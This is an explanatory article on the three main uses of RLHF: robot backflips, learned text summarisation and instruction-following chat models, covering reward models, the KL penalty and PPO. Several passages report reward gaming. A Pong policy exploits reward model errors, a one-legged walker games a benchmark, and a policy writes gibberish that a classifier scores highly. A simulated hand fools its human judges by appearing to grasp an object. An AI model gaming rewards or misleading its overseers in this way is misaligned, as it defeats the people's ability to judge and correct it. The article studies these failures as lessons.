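# The three meanings of RLHF: backflipping robots, learned summaries and instruction-following chat models

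## What the name means and the parts the three projects share

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. People compare samples of what the system does and pick the ones they prefer. A second system learns to predict their choices, and the original system then learns to do what the second predicts people will prefer.

People who read that a system "was trained with RLHF" may think of any of three projects. The first was a collaboration between the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how the project used people's choices between short video clips to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari video games. One of the robots learned to do a backflip.

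OpenAI then moved to text and trained language models of the GPT family to write summaries that readers prefer. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describe this work.

The third project, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), trained OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to carry out many kinds of written requests, producing InstructGPT. OpenAI used nearly the same method for its chatbot ChatGPT, and this is what most people now mean by RLHF.

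RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* is a lecture on language models, but its slides still introduce RLHF with an older example, the question "Which is the better backflip?" A jointed body in a physics simulator and a chat assistant have very little in common except the training procedure. Describing that procedure requires a few terms from reinforcement learning.

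### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. A system acts, receives a number called the reward that measures how well it did, and changes so that actions that led to high rewards become more likely. The system picks its actions using a rule called the policy, which gives a probability to each action available in a situation. In all three projects the policy is a neural network, and "training the policy" means adjusting that network.

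The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The situation is the current room temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts out random, so the heater flips on and off and the temperature swings. After many attempts, the policy settles on something like "on below 70, off above" because that behaviour earns more reward. Nobody programmed that rule, but somebody did have to write the reward, which takes one line for a thermostat.

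For many goals, nobody knows how to write the reward function. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a formula over the robot's sensor readings, such as joint angles and camera pixels, and it is not clear what formula would give a high value exactly when the egg is scrambled. An approximate formula is risky because RL will find whatever behaviour makes the reward large. If the reward counts objects removed from the table, a robot can earn the full reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor. Yet anyone can see whether the table is clean.

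The backflip is a task of this kind. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the OpenAI blog post that announced the robot work, describes it as "simple to judge but challenging to specify". Writing has the same difficulty. Researchers had long scored summaries automatically with measures such as ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one, but Stiennon and colleagues cite repeated criticism that these scores track human opinion poorly.

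To get around the problem, all three projects collect a limited number of human judgements and train a network to supply the rest. The two more obvious approaches have practical limits. A person could demonstrate the task for the machine to imitate, but only if they can perform it, and few people could steer a many-jointed body with a non-human shape through a somersault. A person could also watch the machine and reward it directly, but Christiano and colleagues note that RL systems may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than it is practical to have a person watch.

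### The three shared steps

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, define RLHF by three connected processes: collecting feedback, modelling the reward and optimising the policy. The definition is loose enough to cover a robot and a chatbot alike. With the kind of feedback that the three projects used, it comes to this:

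1. People compare outputs. The policy produces some behaviour, either a clip of movement or a piece of text, and a person says which of two or more samples is better. Such a judgement is a comparison. In the language projects most of the judges were labellers, people paid to do this work.
2. Researchers fit a reward model to the comparisons. The reward model is a neural network, separate from the policy, that takes in behaviour or text and gives out a number. Training adjusts it until the samples people preferred tend to score higher than the ones they passed over.
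3. The policy trains to score well on the reward model. This is RL as with the thermostat, except that the reward now comes from a network that has learned to imitate human judgement, so no person has to be present.

Researchers can then repeat the process, with people comparing samples from the improved policy. They do this because a reward model is fitted only on a certain sort of output. Ziegler and colleagues warn that its scores become less trustworthy if the policy has since changed so much that its output is quite unlike that training data.

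The projects need numerical scores, but they ask people to compare outputs rather than give marks out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute numbers in early experiments and found that people had trouble making fine distinctions consistently. Tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Christiano and colleagues also found that comparisons were easier for people to give in some settings. To turn the comparisons into scores, the projects use a statistical method from 1952.

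### From comparisons to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, named after the two statisticians who published it, assumes that every item has a hidden strength, a positive number p. When a judge compares A with B, the chance that A wins is A's share of the total strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). It is convenient to write each strength as exp(r), because the score r can then be any number, negative ones included. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r_A) gives the usual form:

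P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

In RLHF, the scores come from the reward model. For a clip, r_A is the sum of the rewards the model predicts at each moment; for a text, it is a single number for the whole text.

Suppose the reward model gives summary A a score of 2 and summary B a score of 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings is used to estimate the chance that one player beats the other. A difference of 1 in reward score corresponds to a lead of about 174 Elo points.

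The gradual slope suits the data because people disagree, and the same person may choose differently on another day. Under this model, the size of the majority determines the gap between the two scores. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the gap should end up at about 1, and if 95 do, it should be about 3.

Training fits the reward model to the choices people made. For each comparison, the training program computes the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the loss. If a person preferred A and the reward model scored A higher by 1, it gave that choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If it scored A lower by 1, the probability was 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the network's scores a little at a time to lower the average loss over all the comparisons. Because the same network scores every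 sample, it can apply what it learns from one pair to samples that no person has seen, which is the purpose of the reward model.

The Bradley–Terry formula extends to more than two options. Ziegler and colleagues showed labellers four texts at once and asked for the best one, partly because reading the source passage takes time and comparing more texts makes better use of that time. The chance of picking a given text is then exp(r) for that text divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. With two texts, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If one text scores 1 higher than the other three, which are tied, labellers should pick it about 48% of the time.

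One property of the formula is easy to overlook. The scores enter only through r_A − r_B, so adding the same constant c to both changes nothing:

(r_A + c) − (r_B + c) = r_A − r_B

Scores of 2 and 1, of 102 and 101, and of −7 and −8 all predict the same 73% chance that a person will prefer the first output, so no number of comparisons could tell these pairs of scores apart. A reward of 3 therefore means only that an output ranks above one that the same reward model scores at 2, and it may still be unacceptable.

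Researchers have to choose a zero point for the rewards by convention. Christiano and colleagues shift the rewards to average 0, noting that the learning problem leaves their position "underdetermined". Stiennon and colleagues set the zero so that the human-written summaries in their data average 0, and Ouyang and colleagues do the same with example answers written by labellers.

In the language projects, people compared only texts written for the same prompt, the input the model responds to. The constant could therefore even differ from one prompt to the next without changing any prediction, and the comparisons give no direct evidence on whether a summary of one article is better than a summary of another.

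The spread of the scores, however, can be checked against the data. Doubling every score would turn a difference of 1 into a difference of 2, which would change a prediction of 73% to 88%.

### Pretrained language models and supervised fine-tuning

The robot began by moving at random, while the summarisers and InstructGPT started from networks already trained to write, and much of their ability comes from that earlier training.

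A pretrained language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given any opening text, it assigns a probability to every token that might follow. To produce text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and repeats. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

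A pretrained language model already fits the definition of a policy, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. Ziegler and colleagues explicitly treat it as one. They fix the article at the start of the text, let the model continue, and treat the continuation as its attempt at a summary. RL can then start from the pretrained network as it is and adjust it.

A pretrained model may continue a question instead of answering it. In one of Lambert's examples, a model given "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy, because such questions often come in lists. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this directly by continuing the next-token training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Each example pairs an input with a good response, which the model learns to imitate. After this training, it answers the same question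 with "Paris". The examples for the 2020 summarisers were Reddit posts with summaries by the people who had posted them, while labellers wrote example answers for InstructGPT.

SFT trains a model to answer by imitating examples, and Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that imitation falls short. The imitation objective does not distinguish errors that matter, such as an invented fact, from harmless differences, such as a different synonym. It also rewards the model for reproducing every example, including the careless ones. In a comparison, a person judges the quality of complete responses and can prefer one that is better than any of the examples.

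SFT is still useful beforehand. In the 2020 project, the fine-tuned model wrote many of the first summaries that people compared, and both the policy and the reward model started from it. But SFT isn't required, even for text, since the policy in Ziegler and colleagues' basic procedure starts as a copy of the pretrained model.

This causes slight confusion about how the steps are numbered. Ouyang and colleagues also describe three steps, but their first is SFT, their second is collecting comparisons and fitting the reward model, and their third is RL. Lambert's textbook counts in much the same way, while Casper and colleagues make pretraining an optional "step 0" and collecting human feedback step 1. An account of RLHF that starts with imitating example answers describes how to train a language model, since the robot project had no such step.

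## First meaning: teaching a simulated robot to backflip

Hopper, the robot that learned to backflip, is a single leg with three motorised joints. It exists only in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that calculates how the leg would move when its motors push. The simulator can run much faster than real time, and the robot can fall over thousands of times without breaking.

Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work for tasks people can judge but not demonstrate, and would let non-experts do the teaching without spending much time.

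### What the project took from earlier work

Learning from human rankings was several years old by 2017. Christiano and colleagues say their basic approach is the same as that of a French group whose work began with swarms of robots. In a swarm, an expert may know what the robots should achieve together without knowing what reward each one should get. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the robot gives a complete demonstration and the expert says whether it beats the best one so far. A program then updates its estimate of what the expert values and chooses the next behaviour to show. The estimate is a weighted sum of the time the robot spends in each of a set of states. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two small test problems, getting a car up a hill and treating a simulated cancer.

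The idea of asking about short stretches of behaviour came from Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, also in 2012. But their experiments used artificial answers drawn from their own statistical model of a judge. They also assumed that they could restart the system in any state. The clips in the 2017 project generally began from different states, which made comparisons harder to interpret because one robot may have had a better start.

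A third predecessor was TAMER, a framework by Bradley Knox and Peter Stone in which a person gives numerical feedback and a model learns to predict it. TAMER already had a learned reward, but Knox and Stone used it on much simpler tasks. As Lee, Smith and Abbeel note in *PEBBLE* (2021), the approach has been hard to scale because people struggle to score behaviour reliably with numbers.

Christiano and colleagues mainly added scale. Akrour's group had worked with systems that had at most four degrees of freedom, or independent ways to move. The 2017 project used simulated bodies with dozens, as well as games that the system saw only as images. A weighted sum of chosen features could not describe good performance in these settings, so the project used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model. Short clips kept the human work manageable. The project collected roughly a hundred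 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group had, with less than ten times as much human time.

### The training loop

The three steps described earlier run at the same time. A program repeatedly picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the policy's behaviour and sends them to a human judge. The policy keeps training while the judge compares them, and the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it.

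The judge sees the two clips side by side and can answer "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The program discards the "can't tell" answers. For the standard test tasks, the judges were contractors, who received a sentence or two about each task and were told to pick the clip in which "better things happen". For Hopper's ordinary task, hopping forwards, they had to compare how far the robot moved to the right and then, if the clips were roughly level, how high it was. Contractors who judged Atari clips first played the game for five minutes. On average, contractors took three to five seconds to answer.

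People make comparisons most frequently at the start of training. In the robot tasks, a quarter of all comparisons were of the random movements of an untrained policy. The rate of comparisons then fell steadily, to half its initial level after two million time steps. The early comparisons give the reward model a reasonable starting point, and the later ones correct it as the robot gets into new situations.

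### Fitting a reward to whole clips

A clip of a simulated robot lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task. The reward model gives a reward to every step, but the judge only says which whole clip is better. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore uses the sum for each clip, and gives a probability P₁ that a person prefers the first clip and P₂ = 1 − P₁ that they prefer the second. The loss is the same negative logarithm as before, written so that it also covers ties:

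loss = − Σ [ μ₁ log P₁ + μ₂ log P₂ ]

where μ₁ and μ₂ record the answer. If the judge chose the first clip, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If the judge called a tie, both are one half. A tie therefore pulls the two sums together: the loss for that comparison is lowest, at 0.69, when the sums are equal, and rises to 0.81 when they differ by 1.

The reward model gets no labels for which moment of a clip made it better, so it can learn this only because similar moments appear in many different clips. If people keep preferring clips that include a certain kind of push-off, whatever else happens in them, the loss falls when the model gives that push-off a high reward.

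The project made three changes to this basic recipe.

The first allows for careless judges. Under the plain formula, a large enough difference in reward makes the better clip practically certain to win, but people press the wrong key now and then however obvious the answer is. The program therefore assumes a 10% chance that the judge answers at random:

P′ = 0.9 × P + 0.05

A one-point difference now means about a 71% chance of preference instead of 73%, and no difference can push the chance above 95%. This matters most for isolated mistakes. Suppose the reward model scores one clip 10 points higher than another and the judge picks the other. Under the plain formula, that answer adds 10 to the loss, and training would distort the model's other scores to reduce it. With the allowance, the answer adds only 3.

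Second, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once, usually three, and averaged their predictions after putting them on a common scale. They trained each model on its own random sample of the comparisons, with repeats allowed. Such a sample misses about 37% of the comparisons on average, and they held back that same fraction to check that each model could predict answers it had not trained on.

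The last change uses the three models to choose which pairs of clips to show the judge. The program draws ten times as many pairs as it needs, has each model predict the judge's answer, and sends the judge the pairs on which the predictions differ most. If all three models give the left clip a 90% chance of being preferred, the judge's answer would probably improve them little. If they give it 90%, 50% and 10%, the answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and in some tasks it worked less well than picking pairs at random.

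### Training the policy on a moving target

Once there is a reward for every time step, the policy can be trained with ordinary RL, except that the reward model keeps changing, so the policy may have to unlearn behaviour that an earlier version rewarded. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy gradient methods, which make an action more likely when it led to more reward than expected and which had worked well with changing rewards in earlier research. For the robots they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the policy can move in a single update. For the Atari games they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which trains on several copies of the game in parallel. They kept the usual settings for both, except that they gave TRPO a larger bonus for trying varied actions, so that the policy would not settle too early on behaviour rewarded by the first version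 of the reward model.

They also removed other clues about the goal. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over, which hints that falling is bad. They replaced these endings with a penalty that the system had to learn about like everything else. In the Atari games they blacked out the score on the screen, and in the racing game Enduro they also blacked out the speedometer.

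### The backflip

Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat the flip after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The researchers made the comparisons themselves, so this result does not show that an outsider could have taught the robot. The contractors' work on the standard tasks is better evidence for that. At the start, neither clip in a pair looks like a backflip, but a judge can still say which is closer, and the policy then produces more clips like that one for the judge to compare.

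Meanwhile, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI. Nine hundred pairs of 1.5-second clips total 45 minutes of video, so the judges saw about 1% of what the robot did.

For comparison, the researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. OpenAI published the code, which comes down to one formula:

reward = backward spin × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × effort + 0.05 × backward drift)

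Backward spin is how fast the body is rotating backwards. Effort is high when the motors push the joints in the direction they are already moving. The formula rewards spinning backwards, and the reward is larger if the robot is high up, pushing hard and travelling backwards as it spins. A robot trained on this formula can do a backflip, but OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on human choices.

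The comparison is informal and rests on two videos and the researchers' own taste, since there is no official score for a backflip. The formula also shows that someone who knows which sensor readings to combine and has an afternoon to adjust the weights can specify a backflip, although the judge didn't need to know about the sensors or the weights.

Two other new behaviours required a similar amount of human feedback. Half-Cheetah, a two-legged simulated runner, learned to move forwards on one leg from 800 comparisons. In Enduro, where the normal aim is to overtake other cars, the system learned to drive level with them for much of the time from about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background scenery disrupted this behaviour.

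### Tests on tasks with a known score

A video of a backflip is hard to grade, so most of the experiments used tasks that already had a reward function. When the system trained on human comparisons, the researchers hid the reward from it and used the reward only to measure its performance. They compared the results with training on the true reward and training on synthetic comparisons, in which a program always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

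With 700 human comparisons per task, the system performed nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as ordinary RL with the true reward, although training was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, the system did slightly better than ordinary RL with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this is because a learned reward guides the policy earlier by giving credit to behaviour that usually comes before success.

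People clearly beat the synthetic judge on one task, with a four-legged robot called Ant. The contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. The official reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus helped less than the contractors' choices.

The Atari games were harder. The researchers used 5,500 human comparisons for each of seven games. The system improved on most of them, but the human comparisons were often only as good as a set of synthetic ones 40% smaller. Possible reasons include errors, disagreement between contractors, and contractors' uneven working hours, which bunched their answers together at certain stages of training. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the system matched or nearly matched RL on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, but synthetic comparisons never caught up with it in Space Invaders or Breakout.

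The clearest failure was Qbert, in which the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its blocks. With human feedback, the system never got past the first level. Short clips of this game can be confusing, and people can give little useful feedback on clips they can't follow.

In Enduro, by contrast, the system trained on the contractors' choices outperformed the same kind of algorithm trained on the true score. A player that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so the true score gives it almost nothing to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), in *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement of the project, call the Enduro results superhuman. According to the paper itself, DQN, an older RL algorithm, had reached about the same level using the true score.

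The results from human feedback come from a single run per task, while the others average three or five runs, so small gaps between them mean little. The contractors had instructions describing each task's goal, so the tests measure how well people can convey a known goal through a few thousand clicks.

### Why the questions have to continue

Christiano and colleagues then used synthetic comparisons to test which parts of the method mattered, removing one part at a time. The most revealing change was to collect all the comparisons at the start of training.

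In Pong, two players knock a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. When trained only on early comparisons, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The reward model had been trained only on clips of a beginner. A beginner at Pong misses constantly and seldom scores, so the clips probably contained plenty of evidence that missing the ball is bad but very little about winning a point. The reward model captured only the part of the goal that the clips covered. Once the policy could return every shot, its play was unlike anything in those clips, and the predicted rewards became unreliable. Leike and colleagues explain that the reward model can then overestimate the reward, and the policy learns whatever behaviour benefits from the error.

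If the questions continue, the mistake doesn't last, because the judge eventually compares a clip of more rallying with a clip of a point being won, and picks the point. The rallies are an early example of over-optimisation, in which training against a reward model raises the score it gives while real performance gets worse. The project's main defence against this was to keep asking new questions throughout training.

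The researchers also tested showing people single frames instead of clips, and the robots learned much less from the same number of answers. People need a moment to understand any scene, but watching a second or so of movement after that takes little extra time. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips for which understanding the scene no longer took up most of the time needed to answer.

The researchers also tried giving the reward model the exact total reward of each clip instead of a comparison. Although an exact total carries more information than a choice between two clips, it worked much worse on the robot tasks. The rewards varied so widely in size that the model had trouble fitting them, whereas with comparisons it only had to get the order and rough distance right. On the Atari games, where the researchers had limited all rewards to a narrow range, neither form was consistently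 better. So comparisons are not only easier for people to give but also work better on some tasks, even when the judge never makes a mistake.

### The hand that seemed to hold an object

Continuing to ask questions helps only if the answers are right. OpenAI reports a case in which the judge's answers were wrong. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that on the judge's flat screen it appeared to be holding the object.

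Here the reward model may have predicted the judges' choices accurately, whereas in the Pong failure it was wrong about what a judge would prefer. The judges did prefer those clips, but they were mistaken about what had happened in the simulator. More comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the behavior.

The policy tried many positions, and the ones that happened to look like a grasp earned reward, which explains the behavior without any intention to deceive. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, and this solved the problem in that case. It worked because they had noticed the illusion and knew what information the judges were missing.

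### What it cost

Christiano and colleagues estimated that each Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour. The computing figure covers a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, at around $700 a month. The labour figure covers 5,000 comparisons, or roughly five hours of work, at the US minimum wage.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" concluded that asking people fewer questions would save little more, since their time already cost about as much as the computing. That holds for a simulator, where extra experience for the policy is cheap. A physical robot would wear down over 70 hours of practice, and someone would have to supervise it and reset the scene.

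### Preference learning in robotics since 2017

Later researchers needed far fewer comparisons. Lee and colleagues used their PEBBLE method to teach a simulated Hopper to backflip with 50. They made two main changes. Before asking for any comparisons, they let the robot explore by rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it had already visited, so that the first clips the judge saw showed a variety of movements. They also switched to an RL algorithm that stores old experience and reuses it. The stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes, so they recalculated all of them after every update.

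The drop from 900 comparisons to 50 is impressive but not a controlled measurement, since different people judged different training runs by eye. Three walking and running tasks with known rewards provide more careful evidence. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as its underlying RL algorithm did when trained on the true reward, while a version of the 2017 method did not match its own RL algorithm trained that way.

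Lee and colleagues also found an example of how a written reward can mislead. A simulated two-legged walker earned the maximum score on a standard benchmark while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, they trained it to walk on both legs.

Some researchers have gone further and dropped the separate reward model. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that this kind of training can involve up to four networks, with errors in the reward model passing into the others. One of those networks usually estimates Q, the total future reward to expect after taking an action in a given state. For a fixed policy, the reward for a single step is just Q minus the discounted value of what comes next:

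r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)]

Here s is the state, a the action, s′ the next state, V the expected future reward from there, and γ a factor slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Hejna and Sadigh replaced the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with this expression, so that the comparisons train Q directly. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't affect the comparisons, but it does change Q, which could keep rising indefinitely, so they added a penalty on large rewards. On simulated tasks with a fixed set of human comparisons, the method performed about as well as much larger reward models.

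In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a physical robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. Peeling quality is a matter of degree and partly of taste. The arm first learned by imitating 50 to 200 strokes that people performed by remote control. One expert then scored the recorded strokes for thickness and overall quality, and a reward model learned to predict the scores. A second, small network learned to correct the arm's movements, imitating the high-scoring strokes most closely. This improved performance by up to 40%, although the before-and-after comparisons used only five trials each. Because the expert scored strokes instead of comparing them, the feedback was closer to TAMER's than to the backflip's.

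Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, kept the comparisons but found that a single overall preference is too vague for long tasks. When a robot moves toast to a plate, it may use its fingers in one attempt, which is unhygienic, and use the spatula but drop the toast in another, so it isn't obvious which attempt is better overall. The researchers let people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the two attempts on each one. For the toast task, 295 pairs of attempts produced more than 1,400 separate judgements. Across four tasks on a real arm, the method beat the next best one by an average of 38 percentage points. But in one of the simulated tasks, its lead over ordinary comparisons was within the margin of error (84% success against 79%).

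Torne and colleagues also say that the 2017 project used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), but this is a mistake, as PPO was used in the later language projects. Their other claim, that PPO needs too much practice for a physical robot, is a fair reason to choose another algorithm.

Other robotics work still uses comparisons, but a human does not have to make them. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, trained a general reward model on over a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, and generated the comparisons automatically. They ranked a successful attempt above a failed one, a video of the requested task above a video of another task, and a video played forwards above one in which part of the action runs backwards. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) uses a vision-language model, an AI system that takes both images and text, to judge a simulated arm. Wulff, Tavella and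 colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment*, used a trained model to rank a robot's outputs by how well its description of each step matched its movements.

Where people are still involved, they may take over the robot's controls instead of watching clips. Taking over in the middle of a task suggests that the person prefers their own action to the robot's. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses these interventions to guide the training of a robot arm, and *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a related idea to robots already at work with a person standing by. In *PreferenceFlow* (2026), a preference model trained on interventions steers the robot's movements as it acts, without changing the policy.

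## Second meaning: learning to summarise text

In 2019, three of the researchers behind the robot experiments joined a project that applied the same procedure to text. The policy was GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Ziegler and colleagues chose language because people express complicated wishes in words and several proposals for supervising more capable AI systems depend on people and machines communicating in ordinary language.

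### Changing the style of a story

Before trying summaries, the researchers tested the method on an easier task, in which GPT-2 continued a short passage from a book by 24 tokens. Labellers picked the happiest of four continuations in one version of the task and the most vividly descriptive in the other.

In one test passage, three people walk up to the counter of a police station. The original model had one of them ask to speak to an officer. After training on 5,000 human choices, the model wrote that the constable "smiled at them and waved them in, his eyes twinkling".

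Labellers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's for 88% of passages in the happiness task and 86% in the descriptive one. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 did not improve the results. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks need little data because models already learn a lot about sentiment during pretraining. Earlier research had found that a pretrained model could learn to classify sentiment from very few labelled examples.

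The researchers also trained a version of GPT-2 without human choices, using rewards from a classifier, a small network that had learned from Amazon reviews to tell positive text from negative. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices for 77% of passages, presumably because a happy scene in a novel has little in common with a favourable product review.

### The KL penalty

The researchers also used the classifier to test what happens when RL trains a language model without any restraint. The policy continued every opening passage with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier gave a 99.97% chance of being positive. The classifier had learned from real reviews, so its scores for nonsense were meaningless, and RL had trained the policy to produce nonsense that scored very highly.

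To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward, following earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues:

R = r − β log(π / ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a text, π is the current policy's probability of writing that text, and ρ is the original model's probability of writing it. β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy is ten times as likely as the original model to write a certain text, log(π/ρ) is 2.3, and with β = 0.1 the text loses 0.23 points. A policy that keeps writing gibberish receives a large penalty, because the original model would almost never write it.

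The average of log(π/ρ) over the texts that the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is measured in nats, and for happy continuations the researchers aimed for 10. Over 24 tokens, this means the policy typically gives each token it writes about 1.5 times the probability that the original model would have given it. During training, the researchers raised β when the divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below.

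The penalty encourages varied output and keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks it was also part of the goal, because labellers judged only how happy or descriptive a continuation was, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

The best possible policy under this penalty has an exact form. For a given prompt, the probability it gives to a text y is

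π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever total makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the formula for R shows why. The average penalised reward becomes

average R = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The average is therefore highest when π equals π*.

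Suppose the original model can write only two summaries of a post, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies A's probability by exp(0), which is 1, and B's by exp(2), which is about 7.39. This gives 0.9 and 0.739. Dividing each by their total, 1.639, gives about 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B. The best policy still writes the lower-scoring summary more than half the time, because the original model was nine times as likely to write A as B.

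At that point both summaries have the same penalised reward, about 0.25. The penalty has raised A's reward a little because the policy now writes A less often than the original model did, and it has removed most of B's lead because the policy writes B more often. Moving more probability from one to the other would not increase the average penalised reward.

With β = 0.1, the multiplier for B is exp(10), or about 22,000, and B's probability rises to 0.9996.

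The arbitrary zero point of the rewards doesn't matter here. Adding a constant to both rewards multiplies both weights by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by Z.

Training may stop well short of the best policy. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum for their classifier reward and found that the policy was still significantly short of it after their usual 2 million training texts, although longer training largely closed the gap. The 2020 project set β at 0.05, so in the optimal policy a one-point lead in reward would multiply a summary's odds by exp(20), or nearly 500 million. The amount of training can therefore matter as much as the penalty to how far the policy moves.

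### PPO on text

The formula for π* is hard to use directly because Z is a sum over every possible text. RL instead moves the policy towards π* in small steps. Both summarisation projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017.

The reward model scores only the finished text. To estimate which tokens helped, PPO trains another network, called the value function, to predict the final reward from the text so far. If the prediction is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, the token's advantage is roughly 0.3. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. For each token, it tries to increase

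min( qA, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where A is the advantage and q is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the text. The clip function keeps q between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With the common setting of ε = 0.2, a helpful token that started with a probability of 0.10 gets no further push once it reaches 0.12. The policy then writes a new batch of texts, and the process repeats.

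This limit in PPO applies to the policy's change from a very recent version of itself, so many small steps can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty instead measures the policy's total distance from the original model.

Ziegler and colleagues tried to save computation by having the policy and the reward model share one network. They could not get this to work because they had far less data for the reward model (at most 60,000 human judgements) than for the policy (2 million texts). Training the shared network enough to keep it good at predicting judgements made it overfit, meaning it fit the particular examples too closely.

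Stiennon and colleagues later used separate networks for the policy and the value function as well. In a shared network, early updates to the value function can damage what the policy learned in pretraining. They initialised the separate value function as a copy of the reward model. This led to clearly higher rewards but needed more memory.

### A reversed sign

One night during the 2019 project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce the text labellers liked least. Reversing all of R normally produces incoherent text, because the KL penalty becomes a bonus for unnatural writing. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty itself, so the penalty kept its intended effect and the model kept writing fluent English.

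The instructions for the happiness task told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. With the reward reversed, the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota assembly line stop production.

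The accident shows how little the training procedure distinguishes between good and bad goals. The reward model had learned what people found offensive, and one wrong sign caused training to reward the language model for producing it.

### Smart copiers

For the summarisation tasks, GPT-2 read either a Reddit post or a news article from CNN or the *Daily Mail*, followed by "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read". It then wrote up to 75 tokens. Labellers chose the best of four summaries, and the main models used 60,000 of these choices.

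Labellers preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But the model was mostly copying, lifting whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. A program that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the trained model 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

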